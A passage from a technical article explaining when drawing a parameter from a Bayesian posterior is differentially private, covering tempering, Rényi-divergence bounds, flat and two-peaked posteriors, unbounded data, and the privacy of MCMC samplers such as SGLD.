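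- Each record's log-likelihood is concave in θ, and its slope never exceeds a number G.
- The logarithm of the prior is *strongly concave*, which means that it curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least m. For a Gaussian prior with variance τ² in each coordinate, m = 1/τ².

Their proof treats the privacy loss as a random quantity, since it depends on which θ the curator happens to draw. Two neighbouring datasets differ in one record, so the slope of the loss as a function of θ is at most 2βG. The tempered posterior inherits the strong concavity of the prior, because adding concave log-likelihoods can only increase the downward curvature. Under such a distribution, a function with a limited slope rarely strays far from its average. Minami and colleagues show that the average loss is at most 2G²β²/m and that the probability of exceeding the average by t is at most

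$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{m\,t^2}{8G^2\beta^2}\right).$$

Large losses remain possible, but their probability is small enough for δ to cover. For ε up to 1, the draw is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

$$\beta\le\frac{\varepsilon}{2G}\sqrt{\frac{m}{1+2\ln(1/\delta)}}.$$

A stronger prior allows a larger β because it limits how much the posterior shifts when a record changes. The earlier bounds are the same for every prior on a given range of parameters.

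Gopi, Lee and Liu (2022), in *Private Convex Optimization via Exponential Mechanism*, later proved a bound of this type for two densities proportional to e^{−F} and e^{−F̃}, where F and F̃ both curve upwards at a rate of at least μ and the slope of their difference is at most G̃. Telling these two distributions apart is at least as hard as telling apart two Gaussians with variance 1 whose means differ by G̃/√μ. The bound cannot be improved in general, since two Gaussians with the same variance meet it exactly. For a tempered posterior that satisfies the assumptions of Minami and colleagues, G̃ is 2βG and μ is m, so the distance between the means is 2βG/√m.

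Take logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1 and a Gaussian prior of variance 1, so G = 1 and m = 1. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Minami and colleagues' condition allows β up to 0.093, and Gopi and colleagues' bound allows about 0.118. Without tempering, Gopi and colleagues' bound gives an ε of about 11 at the same δ, which is a very weak guarantee. Strong concavity also limits how far one record can move the peak, so in models like this one the curator could instead add noise of a fixed size to the MAP estimate.

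Allowing a δ above zero can improve accuracy considerably when a model has many parameters. For convex losses on a bounded region with d parameters, Gopi and colleagues compare how far the average loss of the published θ exceeds the minimum. Under pure differential privacy, the excess for the exponential mechanism grows in proportion to d. If the curator adds a squared penalty to the loss and accepts a small δ, the excess grows only in proportion to √d, and no (ε, δ)-differentially private method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

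All these results assume an exact draw from the posterior, but in practice programs usually approximate one with a long random walk through the parameter values. Minami and colleagues show that if the program's output distribution is within total variation distance γ of the intended one, δ rises by (1 + e^ε)γ. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, γ must therefore be well below one in a million.

### An exact formula for the divergence

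Zhou and Liu (2026), in *On Inherent Privacy of Posterior Sampling*, brought the bounded and unbounded cases into one framework. They measure the difference between neighbouring posteriors P and Q by the *Rényi divergence* of order α, for α greater than 1:

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\!\left[\left(\frac{P(\theta)}{Q(\theta)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right].$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over draws of θ from P. The ratio inside the brackets is e raised to the privacy loss, so the divergence is a kind of average loss that gives more weight to large losses as α grows. As α goes to infinity, the divergence approaches the largest loss, and keeping that at or below ε for all neighbouring pairs is exactly ε-differential privacy. At a finite α, a divergence of at most D for all neighbouring pairs implies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = D + ln(1/δ)/(α−1), for any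 δ between 0 and 1.

As in the earlier proof, the privacy loss is r(θ) plus the logarithm of Z(x′)/Z(x). Zhou and Liu rewrite the second part as an average over the posterior. At each θ, the quantity integrated in Z(x′) is e^{−r(θ)} times the one in Z(x), and dividing by Z(x) turns the integral into an average:

$$\frac{Z(x')}{Z(x)}=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\big[e^{-r(\theta)}\big].$$

In the drug trial, this average is 0.63. It is also the density ratio at θ = 0.5, where both outcomes are equally likely and the likelihood ratio is 1. Substituting the average into the definition gives the exact divergence:

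$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\ln\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\big[e^{-r(\theta)}\big]+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\big[e^{(\alpha-1)r(\theta)}\big].$$

The privacy of a draw thus depends only on how r(θ), the log-likelihood ratio for the swapped record, varies across the posterior. Adding a constant to r has no effect, because the constant cancels between the two terms. For example, if the new record is half as likely as the old one at every θ, the posterior does not change.

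Suppose first that r always lies between a and b. Then the first term is at most −a and the second is at most b, so the divergence is at most b − a for every α. A draw is therefore ε-differentially private with ε = b − a. The range b − a is never larger than the 2C of Dimitrakakis and colleagues, and it is smaller when r is not centred on zero.

At finite α the true limit is lower, because the two terms cannot both reach their maximum. The first does so only if r equals a at every draw, and the second only if r equals b at every draw. Zhou and Liu show that in the worst case r takes only the values a and b, and they calculate the resulting limit. For α = 2 it is ln((1 + cosh R)/2), where R = b − a and cosh R is the average of e^R and e^{−R}.

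They apply this to *categorical* data, where each record falls into one of several categories and θ lists the category probabilities. Swapping a record from category k to category j changes the log-likelihood by ln(θⱼ/θₖ), which is unbounded if a probability can approach zero. Keeping every probability between η and 1 − η limits R to 2 ln((1−η)/η), whatever the prior.

| Allowed range of probabilities | Limit at α = 2 | Limit for every α (pure ε) |
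|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 7.80 | 9.19 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 3.03 | 4.39 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.65 | 1.70 |

The middle row is the drug trial, with its two categories and its range from 0.1 to 0.9. With an ε of 4.39, the density can change by a factor of up to 81, so an attacker who starts with even odds could end up with odds of 81 to 1.

A very large trial in which nearly everyone recovers comes close to this limit. Its posterior concentrates near 0.9, where a recovery is nine times as likely as a non-recovery. Changing one recovery to a non-recovery then divides the normalising constant by almost 9 and multiplies the likelihood at θ = 0.1 by 9, so the posterior density there rises by a factor of almost 81. A draw near 0.1 would be extremely unlikely in such a trial, but pure differential privacy has to hold for every possible output, however unlikely.

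Zhou and Liu's second case allows an unbounded r, provided that it is *sub-Gaussian*. This means that large deviations of r from its posterior average μ are no more common than for a Gaussian of some variance σ², in the sense that

$$\ln \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\big[e^{t(r(\theta)-\mu)}\big]\le \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}\quad\text{for every } t.$$

Setting t = −1 bounds the first term of the exact formula by −μ + σ²/2, and setting t = α − 1 bounds the second by μ + (α−1)σ²/2. The μ terms cancel when these are added, so the divergence is at most ασ²/2. If one σ² works for all neighbouring pairs, a draw has the same privacy guarantee as a number with sensitivity σ released with Gaussian noise of variance 1. This bound gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy, but not pure differential privacy, because it grows without limit as α increases.

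The sub-Gaussian limit is also useful when r is bounded, because any quantity with range R is sub-Gaussian with σ = R/2. This matters for repeated draws, whose Rényi divergences add up. Suppose tempering has reduced R to 0.1 and the curator publishes 100 draws. Adding up the pure guarantees gives ε = 10. The sub-Gaussian limit gives a total divergence of at most 0.125α, which at α = 11.5 converts to ε ≈ 2.8 with δ = 10⁻⁶.

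For logistic regression with inputs of length at most G and a Gaussian prior of variance τ², Zhou and Liu find that σ² is at most 4G²τ². The divergence is then at most 2αG²τ², which matches the bound of Gopi and colleagues. If neighbouring datasets may differ only in one record's label, the limit falls to a quarter of that, because this halves the slope of r. The limit does not depend on the number of records, because the logistic log-likelihood becomes almost straight at large parameter values, where only the prior guarantees any curvature. More data normally reduces the effect of one record by making the posterior more sharply curved, but this is not guaranteed at those values.

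## What happens when the posterior is flat or has two peaks?

A small change in a posterior's density can move its highest point a long way, both when the posterior is nearly flat and when it has two distant peaks of similar height. The two-peak case is the simpler example.

### Two candidates a distance M apart

Suppose a health agency wants to know which of two wells caused an outbreak. The wells lie M kilometres apart along a road, at θ = 0 and θ = M, and the agency considers them equally likely before seeing any data. Each patient lives near one well or the other. Under the agency's model, a patient is e ≈ 2.72 times as likely to live near the contaminated well as near the other, so each record adds 1 to the log-posterior of the well near that patient, relative to the other well's.

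Of 101 patients, 51 live near the first well and 50 near the second. The first well leads by 1 and has posterior probability e/(1+e), or 0.731. Replacing one of the 51 with a patient who lives near the second well puts the first well behind by 1 and lowers its probability to 0.269.

| Distance M (km) | Movement of the peak (km) | Loss with Laplace noise of scale 1 km | Chance of drawing the first well | Loss of the draw |
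|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.731 → 0.269 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.731 → 0.269 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.731 → 0.269 | 1 |

The wells' posterior probabilities change by a factor of e whatever M is, because they don't depend on the distance between the wells. The change can be larger on other datasets. If the first well is already much less probable than the second, the same swap divides its probability by almost e². No swap can change a probability by more than a factor of e², so a draw from the posterior is 2-differentially private, as the theorem for bounded log-likelihoods also implies.

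An agency that knows M in advance can get the same guarantee by adding Laplace noise with scale M/2. If readers then round the noisy location to the nearer well, they get the wrong one 18% of the time, even if all 101 patients live near the same well. A posterior draw would be wrong in that case with probability e⁻¹⁰¹. With 51 patients near one well and 50 near the other, the draw picks the well with fewer patients 27% of the time, so rounding the noisy location is more accurate.

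The same happens with continuous parameters. *Γ-convergence of Onsager–Machlup functionals. Part I* (Ayanbayev, Klebanov and colleagues, 2021) considers a mixture of two bell curves of width 1, centred on −r and r, with weights (1−t)/2 and (1+t)/2. Changing the sign of t moves the highest point from one curve to the other, a distance of about 2r, but changes the density at any point by a factor of at most (1+t)/(1−t). For r = 5 and t = 0.01, the highest point moves by about 10, while the privacy loss of a draw from the mixture is at most about 0.02.

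The posterior mean is another possible point estimate, and it doesn't jump. *Conditional Generative Models are Provably Robust* (2023) analyzes a model whose prior is a mixture of Gaussians. The MAP estimate is unstable when the observation is near zero, while the posterior mean changes smoothly, especially when the observation is noisy. However, a smooth estimate can still move too far for noise of a fixed size to mask. In the outbreak example, the posterior mean moves from 0.269M to 0.731M, a change of 0.46M, which is unbounded if M is.

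### Why flatness destabilises the peak

In the outbreak example M is a fixed feature of the problem. In linear regression the records themselves determine how far the peak can move. Take the model y = θx plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, with every x and y between −1 and 1. Suppose that all records but one have x = 0. They have no effect on the estimate, because the model predicts zero for them at every θ. The last record has x = 0.01 and y = 1, so the least squares estimate is

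$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i x_iy_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}=\frac{0.01}{0.0001}=100.$$

Changing the last y from 1 to −1 gives −100. With x = 0.0001 instead, the estimate would jump between 10,000 and −10,000.

The size of the jump depends on the slope and curvature of the log-likelihood. The last record contributes −½(y − xθ)², which has slope x(y − xθ). Changing y from 1 to −1 lowers this slope by 2x = 0.02 at every θ. The total slope at the old peak was zero, so it is now −0.02. As θ decreases, the slope rises by the curvature, x² = 0.0001, per unit. It reaches zero again at the new peak, 0.02/0.0001 = 200 units below the old one.

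In general, the peak moves by the change in slope divided by the curvature. Wang (2017), in *Per-instance Differential Privacy*, proves an exact version for smooth losses when a record is added or removed. This version uses the curvature averaged along the line between the old and new estimates. With several parameters, the division becomes multiplication by an inverse matrix. On a nearly flat posterior, the curvature is close to zero, so a small change in slope moves the peak a long way.

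Real regressions can come close to this example. In *Differentially Private Simple Linear Regression*, Alabi, McMillan and colleagues (2020) studied the Opportunity Atlas, a tool that relates children's adult incomes to their parents' incomes in each neighbourhood. Both incomes are national percentiles between 0 and 1. The datasets typically have 100 to 400 people, and some have as few as 30. The tool publishes the predicted income of children whose parents are at the 25th percentile. Alabi and colleagues point out that this prediction has infinite global sensitivity even though all the data are bounded.

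For example, suppose every parent but one is at income percentile 0.5, their children average 0.5, and the last parent is at 0.501. The fitted line must pass through the last family's point. If that child's percentile changes from 0 to 1, the prediction at 0.25 goes from 125.5 to −124.5, even though percentiles must lie between 0 and 1. Alabi and colleagues add that one person rarely changes the prediction much in datasets typical of practice. In their experiments, least squares was very sensitive when the parents' incomes varied little or the dataset was small.

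### The draw spreads out as the peak moves

To draw from the posterior in the regression through the origin, give θ a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The posterior is then also Gaussian, with mean and standard deviation

$$m=\frac{xy}{x^2+1/\tau^2},\qquad s=\frac{1}{\sqrt{x^2+1/\tau^2}},$$

where (x, y) is the last record. The peak of a Gaussian is its mean, so m is also the MAP estimate. The next table shows what happens when y changes from 1 to −1 with x = 0.01.

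| Prior standard deviation τ | Peak before and after | Movement | Posterior standard deviation s | Movement divided by s | Loss with Laplace noise of scale 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99, −0.99 | 2.0 | 9.95 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50, −50 | 100 | 70.7 | 1.41 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 99, −99 | 198 | 99.5 | 1.99 | 19.8 |

An observer who sees a posterior draw and guesses the dataset with the nearer peak is wrong 46% of the time when τ is 10, 24% when τ is 100, and 16% when τ is 1,000. If the observer instead sees the peak with Laplace noise of scale 10 added, the error rate at τ = 1,000 is only 0.0025%.

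The fifth column stays below 2 for every x and every τ. The swap moves the mean by 2xs² and leaves s unchanged, since s does not depend on y. Dividing by s gives

$$\frac{2x\,s^2}{s}=2xs=\frac{2x}{\sqrt{x^2+1/\tau^2}}<2.$$

If other records have nonzero inputs, their squares add to the sum under the root and make the shift smaller. Under a completely flat prior, the peak moves by 2/x and the posterior has standard deviation 1/x. Making x ten times smaller therefore moves the peak ten times as far but also spreads the draws ten times as widely, so the shift stays at exactly 2 standard deviations.

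Zhou and Liu give the exact variance of the log-likelihood ratio for such a swap of y, and this shift is the square root of that variance. Their general limit replaces the posterior's width with the prior's, so it is very loose when the prior is wide. With inputs up to 1 and τ = 1,000, the limit on the shift is 2,000 standard deviations.

A shift of 2 still gives a weak guarantee, with an ε of about 11 at δ = 10⁻⁶, the same as for the untempered logistic regression in the previous section. Tempering by a factor β lowers the limit on the shift to 2√β. With β = 0.01, the shift is at most 0.2, and ε falls to about 0.83 for swaps of y. When τ is 1,000, this tempering increases the posterior standard deviation from 99.5 to 707.

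### A swap that sharpens the posterior

The limit of 2 depends on both posteriors having the same width, but a swap that changes x also changes the curvature. One example is swapping the last record (0.01, 1) for (1, 1) while keeping the prior standard deviation at 1,000.

| Last record | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 1) | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

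One draw is usually enough to tell these posteriors apart. An observer who guesses (1, 1) if the draw lies between −1.5 and 3.5, and (0.01, 1) otherwise, is wrong about 1.2% of the time, whichever record the dataset holds. A draw of 99 is ordinary under the wide posterior but 98 standard deviations from the centre of the narrow one, and its privacy loss is about 4,800. At ε = 11, a δ of 10⁻⁶ is enough for any swap of y, but this pair needs a δ of about 0.97.

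A posterior draw can reveal that one record was swapped for another even when the posterior's peak doesn't move. With a prior standard deviation of 10, the MAP estimate is 0.990 for both (0.01, 1) and (1, 1), so publishing it with Laplace noise reveals nothing about which of the two records is present. But the posterior standard deviation is 9.95 for the first record and 0.995 for the second. An observer who sees a single posterior draw can identify the record correctly about 88% of the time by checking whether the draw is close to 0.990. Ayanbayev and colleagues illustrate the general point with two Gaussians centred on zero, which have the same mode but can be arbitrarily far apart in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of their densities.

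How much a record changes the posterior's width depends on its *leverage*, which in this model is its squared input divided by the curvature that the other records and the prior supply. Adding a record with leverage μ divides the posterior standard deviation by √(1+μ), and Wang's bound on the privacy loss of a posterior draw includes a term in ln(1+μ) for this change. In the example with τ = 1,000, removing (0.01, 1) leaves only the prior, with standard deviation 1,000. The record (1, 1) then has a leverage of a million, and adding it reduces the standard deviation to about 1. If the other records had squared inputs adding up to 1,000, the same record would have a leverage of about 0.001 and would reduce the standard deviation by only 0.05%.

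Maciazek (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gaussian Process Posterior Sampling*, finds the same two sources of leakage in Gaussian processes, whose posterior is a distribution over functions. The posterior mean leaks information, and so does the covariance, which describes how widely the sampled functions spread and also depends on the private data. Maciazek's guarantees depend mainly on the scale of the covariance and the strength of the ridge penalty. In simulated attacks to detect whether a given record was in the training data, success varied with both quantities as the theory predicted.

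A narrow prior limits how much one record can sharpen the posterior. With inputs up to 1, the posterior's width changes most when x = 0 is swapped for x = 1 and all other inputs are zero. The width then changes by a factor of √(1+τ²), which is about 1,000 for τ = 1,000 but only 1.005 for τ = 0.1. Zhou and Liu obtain a guarantee for swaps that change x, but only if the noise variance exceeds 4τ² times the largest squared input, which here means τ below 0.5. Although their condition is sufficient rather than necessary, the example shows that a prior as wide as 1,000 cannot give useful protection without further changes.

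### What flatness costs in accuracy

A draw from a wide posterior can be far from the true parameter, but so can the estimate it replaces. In the regression with x = 0.01, the least squares estimate of 100 has a standard error of 100, because the data contain very little information about θ. Publishing a draw adds a smaller error.

If the prior and the model are correct, then given the data, the true parameter and the published draw are independent draws from the same posterior. The draw's expected squared error is therefore twice the posterior variance, while the posterior mean's equals the posterior variance. With τ = 1,000, publishing a draw instead of the mean raises the typical error from 99.5 to about 141. Wang and colleagues found the same doubling of squared error for large datasets, but under a correct prior it holds at any sample size. In the outbreak example with 51 patients against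 50, the peak is the correct well with probability 0.731, while the draw is correct with probability 0.731² + 0.269², or 0.607.

The draw also fits the existing data almost as well as the peak does. For a Gaussian posterior, its log-posterior averages only ½ per parameter below the peak's, however flat the posterior is. Wang's formula for the excess loss in ridge regression likewise depends on the number of parameters and the amount of tempering, but not on the curvature. This close fit does not carry over to new inputs, though. With τ = 1,000, the standard deviation of predictions across draws is about 1 at x = 0.01 and about 100 at x = 1.

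*Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) calls a single draw "not particularly useful" in typical applications of Bayesian inference. Analysts who want to include their uncertainty in later calculations need a description of the posterior, or as many draws from it as they like. A published value of 173, for example, does not show whether the posterior around it has a width of 1 or 100.

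Publishing more draws would show the posterior's width and, as Dimitrakakis and colleagues note, could make answers to queries more accurate. But on a flat posterior, privacy weakens quickly as draws are added. The average of N draws has a standard deviation √N times smaller than that of a single draw, so swapping y can shift the average by up to 2√N of its standard deviations, or 20 with 100 draws. With a shift that large, an observer who compares the average with the two candidate peaks would almost never be wrong about which y was used.

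## When does posterior sampling fail to protect the data too?

A posterior draw is private only if swapping one record changes the posterior density by a limited factor, at least wherever draws are likely to fall. Some common models don't meet this condition. Even when a model does, the program meant to sample from its posterior may publish something less private than a true draw.

### Probabilities close to 0 or 1

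The drug trial met the condition because the hospital ruled out recovery probabilities below 0.1 and above 0.9. Without that restriction, the trial follows a *beta-Bernoulli model*, in which each record is a yes or a no and the prior density is proportional to θ^{a−1}(1−θ)^{b−1}, with a and b positive. Replacing a recovery with a non-recovery changes the log-likelihood by |ln(θ/(1−θ))|, which grows without bound as θ approaches 0 or 1. Foulds, Geumlek and colleagues (2016), in *On the Theory and Practice of Privacy-Preserving Bayesian Data Analysis*, explain the failure by noting that some datasets are impossible at these extremes, such as one containing a non-recovery when θ is exactly 1.

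The failure is worst when all n patients recover. Under a uniform prior (a = b = 1), the posterior is then proportional to θⁿ. Changing one patient to a non-recovery makes it proportional to θ^{n−1}(1−θ), and the privacy loss at θ is

$$\ln\frac{\theta}{n(1-\theta)}.$$

In a large trial this loss exceeds 5 in about 0.7% of draws. Adding patients doesn't reduce that share, because the draws move closer to 1, where a single non-recovery is even less likely. At δ = 10⁻⁶, this pair of datasets alone requires ε to be at least about 13.

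A stronger prior helps somewhat. Under the hospital's prior, proportional to θ(1−θ), the same pair needs an ε of about 6.7. Geumlek, Song and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy Mechanisms for Posterior Sampling*, proved that under a beta(a, b) prior, the Rényi divergence between neighbouring posteriors is bounded only for orders α below 1 + min(a, b), which is 2 for the uniform prior and 3 for the hospital's. Pure differential privacy requires a bound at every order, so no beta prior provides it.

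Foulds and colleagues restore the pure guarantee by restricting θ to the range from η to 1 − η, which gives the same ε = 2 ln((1−η)/η) as for other categorical data. A curator who wants a smaller ε must also temper the posterior, which reduces each patient's influence on it.

| Allowed range of θ | ε of an untempered draw | What 1,000 patients count for at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 2.8 | 361 patients |
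| 0.1 to 0.9 | 4.4 | 228 patients |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 9.2 | 109 patients |
| 0.001 to 0.999 | 13.8 | 72 patients |

A narrow range preserves more of the data's influence on the posterior but can exclude the true parameter value. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000 and the curator has set η = 0.01, every sampled risk will be 1% or more, at least ten times the true risk.

Geumlek and colleagues keep the full range of θ and either multiply each record's contribution by a weight r below 1 or strengthen the prior. Either change can keep the divergence at a chosen order below any desired limit. For example, under the uniform prior, a weight of r = 0.1 raises the upper limit on usable orders from 2 to 11. But 1,000 patients then count for only 100, and the guarantee still isn't pure differential privacy, because the privacy loss remains unbounded near θ = 0 and θ = 1.

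### Records of unlimited size

In a model for the mean of a Gaussian, the trouble comes from the data. Suppose the records y₁, …, yₙ are independent draws from a Gaussian with unknown mean θ and known variance σ², and the prior on θ is Gaussian with variance τ². Zhou and Liu calculate the privacy of a draw exactly. When a record y becomes y′, the log-likelihood ratio is

$$r(\theta)=\frac{(y'-\theta)^2-(y-\theta)^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{(y-y')\,\theta}{\sigma^2}+\text{constant}.$$

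The θ² terms cancel, so r is a straight line in θ. Under the posterior, θ is Gaussian with variance σ²/ω, where ω = n + σ²/τ². So r is Gaussian too, and its variance is

$$\frac{(y-y')^2}{\sigma^2\,\omega}.$$

The Rényi divergence of order α is α/2 times this variance. It grows with the square of the difference between the old and new values, so it is unbounded when that difference is unbounded.

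A draw from this posterior is again a noisy average. It equals the posterior mean plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/√ω, which doesn't depend on the records' values. The proof that noise of a fixed size fails therefore applies unchanged. Suppose the bank with 100 accounts uses this model with σ = 50,000 and a flat prior. The noise then has a standard deviation of 5,000, while changing one balance from zero to a billion moves the mean by ten million, or 2,000 standard deviations. Unlike the posterior in the previous section's flat regressions, this one doesn't widen as the possible jump grows.

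Clipping the records is the remedy here, as it is for the average. If the bank clips every record to an interval of length 2kσ, a swap shifts the posterior by at most 2k/√ω of its standard deviations. With k = 3 and a flat prior, the shift is at most 0.6 for 100 records, which gives an ε of about 2.8 at δ = 10⁻⁶. For 10,000 records, the shift is at most 0.06 and ε is about 0.23. The prior counts as σ²/τ² additional records, so a prior with τ = σ/10 counts as 100. A strong prior therefore reduces the shift, but it also pulls the estimate towards its own centre.

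More data improves privacy here, unlike in the beta-Bernoulli model, because each Gaussian record adds the same curvature, 1/σ², at every θ. As the dataset grows, one record's effect on the posterior mean shrinks faster than the posterior's width.

If neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a record, the θ² terms no longer cancel. Removing a record moves and widens the posterior, so the privacy loss grows with the square of the distance from the centre. Zhou and Liu find that the divergence from the larger dataset's posterior to the smaller one's is finite at every order, but the divergence in the other direction is infinite for orders of ω and above. Some leakage remains even if the removed value equals the posterior mean, but it is tiny in a large dataset. With ω = 100 and α = 2, removing a record at the posterior mean gives a divergence of about 0.00005, and removing one 3σ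 away gives about 0.09. Replacing a value 3σ below some centre with one 3σ above it gives 0.36.

In linear regression, the number that replaces ω can be small even when the dataset is large. It depends on how much information the other records give about the parameters in the direction of the removed record's inputs, and they may give none. For inputs of length at most R, Zhou and Liu can therefore guarantee only that this number is at least 1 + σ²/(τ²R²), whatever n is. With R = σ = 1 and a prior standard deviation of 0.1, this allows orders up to 101. With a prior standard deviation of 1,000, it allows only orders below 1.000001, which is useless. Even within the allowed orders, a finite limit requires a bound on how far each record lies from the fitted line.

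Zhou and Liu's bound for swaps that change a record's inputs gets worse as data accumulate, because one of its terms grows with n². With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, σ = 1, and inputs and outcomes at most 1 in size, the bound on the divergence at α = 2 is about 0.17 for 100 records and 8.4 for 1,000. Zhou and Liu attribute this growth to loose steps in the proof, so it isn't evidence that larger regressions leak more.

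### Samplers that have not yet converged

Programs use random walks, called *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) methods, in place of exact draws. A walk's distribution approaches the posterior as it takes more steps. Minami and colleagues showed that if this distribution gets close enough to a private posterior, the walk is nearly as private as an exact draw. Foulds and colleagues object that checking whether it is close enough is generally not feasible.

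One popular method is *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD). Each step moves θ uphill on an estimate of the log-posterior from a small batch of b records, then adds Gaussian noise:

$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta+\frac{h}{2}\Big[\nabla\ln\pi(\theta)+\frac{n}{b}\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}\nabla\ln p(x_i\mid\theta)\Big]+\sqrt{h}\,\xi .$$

Here h is the step size, ∇ is the slope with respect to θ, and ξ is standard Gaussian noise. The method looks promising for privacy because it adds noise at every step and ends near a posterior that may be private. Wang and colleagues had proved privacy guarantees for the first few steps and for a walk that has nearly converged, but not for the steps between.

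Heller and Fetaya (2021) proved in *Can Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Provide Differential Privacy for Deep Learning?* that no general guarantee is possible for those steps. They use the regression y = θx plus noise. In the first dataset, all n records have the same input x and outcome y = cx, so they fit a slope of c exactly. The second dataset is the same except that one record's input and outcome are both halved. That record still fits a slope of c, so the two posteriors have almost the same centre.

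However, the two walks approach c at different speeds. A record pulls θ towards c in proportion to x²(c − θ), so halving x cuts its pull to a quarter, and the second walk falls slightly further behind on every pass through the data. At the start, the wide spread of starting values hides this lag, and by the end both walks have reached c. In between, when n is large, each walk's distribution is so narrow that even a small lag separates the two distributions.

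In Heller and Fetaya's numerical example with about 17.9 million records, an exact draw from the posterior is (0.5, 0.001)-differentially private, but SGLD is not even (38, 0.001)-differentially private after 48 passes through the data. For any δ below 0.5, they can choose n and c to make ε arbitrarily small for the exact draw and arbitrarily large for SGLD stopped before it converges.

The example could be called artificial because every record must lie near a line whose slope the curator already roughly knows. To address this, Heller and Fetaya add a private cleaning step that clips the data, estimates the slope and removes outliers. An exact draw from the cleaned data's posterior is private, but SGLD still fails to be private on that data for every ε and every δ below 1/6.

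They also attacked LeNet5, a small neural network trained with SGLD to recognise handwritten digits. One training set contained an image they had altered so that networks trained without it would misclassify it. A simple classifier guessed whether each of 500 test networks had been trained on the altered image, based on how the network classified that image and the original. The classifier's error rates were low enough to prove a breach of privacy. Clipping the gradients stopped this attack but lowered accuracy by 8%, and a method with clipped gradients may no longer approach the posterior. The failed attack also doesn't prove that the clipped version is private.

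Running the sampler for longer doesn't help if the posterior itself isn't private. In *Differential privacy guarantees of Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms*, Bertazzi, Johnston and colleagues (2025) prove that a sampler whose distribution converges to such a posterior must violate the same privacy guarantee at some step. A sampler that stays private must therefore remain some distance from the posterior. For example, if the posterior isn't (1, 0.5)-differentially private but the sampler is (1, 10⁻⁶)-differentially private, their distributions differ by more than 0.13 in total variation distance on some dataset.

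### Samplers with guarantees of their own

*Tractable MCMC for Private Learning with Pure and Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2023) shows how to keep a pure guarantee with an approximate sampler. Closeness in total variation always leaves a δ above zero, because the sampler might, with small probability, return something far from any exact draw. The method therefore requires that the sampler's output can be paired with an exact draw that is never more than a distance D away. The output is then an exact draw plus an error of at most D. Changing a record can move this error by at most 2D, so Laplace noise of scale 2D/ε′ hides the change. If an exact draw is ε-differentially private, the noisy output is (ε + ε′)-differentially private.

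This pairing exists when the parameters lie in a ball, the posterior density has a positive minimum there, and the total variation distance is small enough. With ten parameters and D = 0.01, for example, the distance must be below about 10⁻²⁸ times the minimum density. Lin and colleagues achieve such small distances with a version of Langevin dynamics that accepts or rejects each proposed step, so that its error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Their complete method first finds a suitable ball privately, and its running time grows almost in proportion to the number of records, n. An earlier sampler with a pure guarantee needed time proportional to n⁴.

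The method requires each record's loss to have a bounded slope and a curvature that stays between a positive minimum and a finite maximum everywhere. Logistic regression with bounded inputs and a squared penalty meets these conditions, but neural networks don't.

Another approach is to prove that the random walk is private at every step, whether or not it has converged. Adding up the privacy losses of all steps gives a bound that grows with the number of steps. But if the curator publishes only the final position, later noise may partly hide what earlier steps revealed. Most earlier proofs of a bound that stops growing required convex losses. Bertazzi and colleagues prove such bounds for Langevin dynamics and SGLD without convexity, and *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (2024) does so for noisy gradient descent, a closely related method.

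These results don't contradict Heller and Fetaya, because a limit that holds at every step can still be very large for a particular model and set of possible records. The results also can't extend to every loss. *It's Our Loss* (2024) constructs non-convex losses for which the final position reveals as much as the whole path. A curator who uses such a sampler therefore has to check that the loss meets the theorem's conditions.

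### The cost of further draws

Even with a perfect sampler, the privacy losses of repeated draws add up. If the curator divides a fixed total ε equally among q draws, each draw needs q times as much tempering, which in a large dataset makes its variance about q times as large. Averaging the q draws divides the variance by q, so the average is no more accurate than a single draw that uses the whole ε.

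Publishing the whole random walk weakens the privacy guarantee further, because Bertazzi and colleagues' upper bound on ε for the full path grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Publishing only the average of the path brings back the original problem, because a long average converges to the posterior mean, which is fully determined by the data. Bertazzi and colleagues therefore add noise to the average, which requires a bound on how far one record can move it.

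Foulds and colleagues ran into these problems when they analysed leaked US military logs from the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. They used *Gibbs sampling*, which redraws one unknown at a time given all the others, and ran it for 200 rounds. Publishing the final state gave a privacy loss of ε = 5 if the sampler had converged. If it had not, the worst-case limit was 400 times as large, or 2,000. For Afghanistan, the single published draw also gave a noisier picture of how the war had changed over time than the last 100 draws combined. Their alternative, which adds noise to summary statistics of the data, allows any number of later draws with no further privacy loss.

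Zhou and Liu point out that a curator can still generate any number of synthetic records from a single draw without further privacy loss. But all of the records share that draw's error, so generating more doesn't reduce it.

### Limiting each record's influence

Restricting the parameters and clipping the data both work by keeping the log-likelihood from changing too much. Jewson, Ghalebikesabi and Holmes (2023), in *Differentially Private Statistical Inference through β-Divergence One Posterior Sampling*, replace the log-likelihood instead. The ordinary posterior charges a parameter value −ln f for each record, where f is the probability or density that the model gives the record. This charge is unbounded as f approaches zero. Their version charges

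$$\ell_\beta(y,\theta)=-\frac{f(y\mid\theta)^{\beta-1}}{\beta-1}+\frac1\beta\int f(z\mid\theta)^{\beta}\,dz$$

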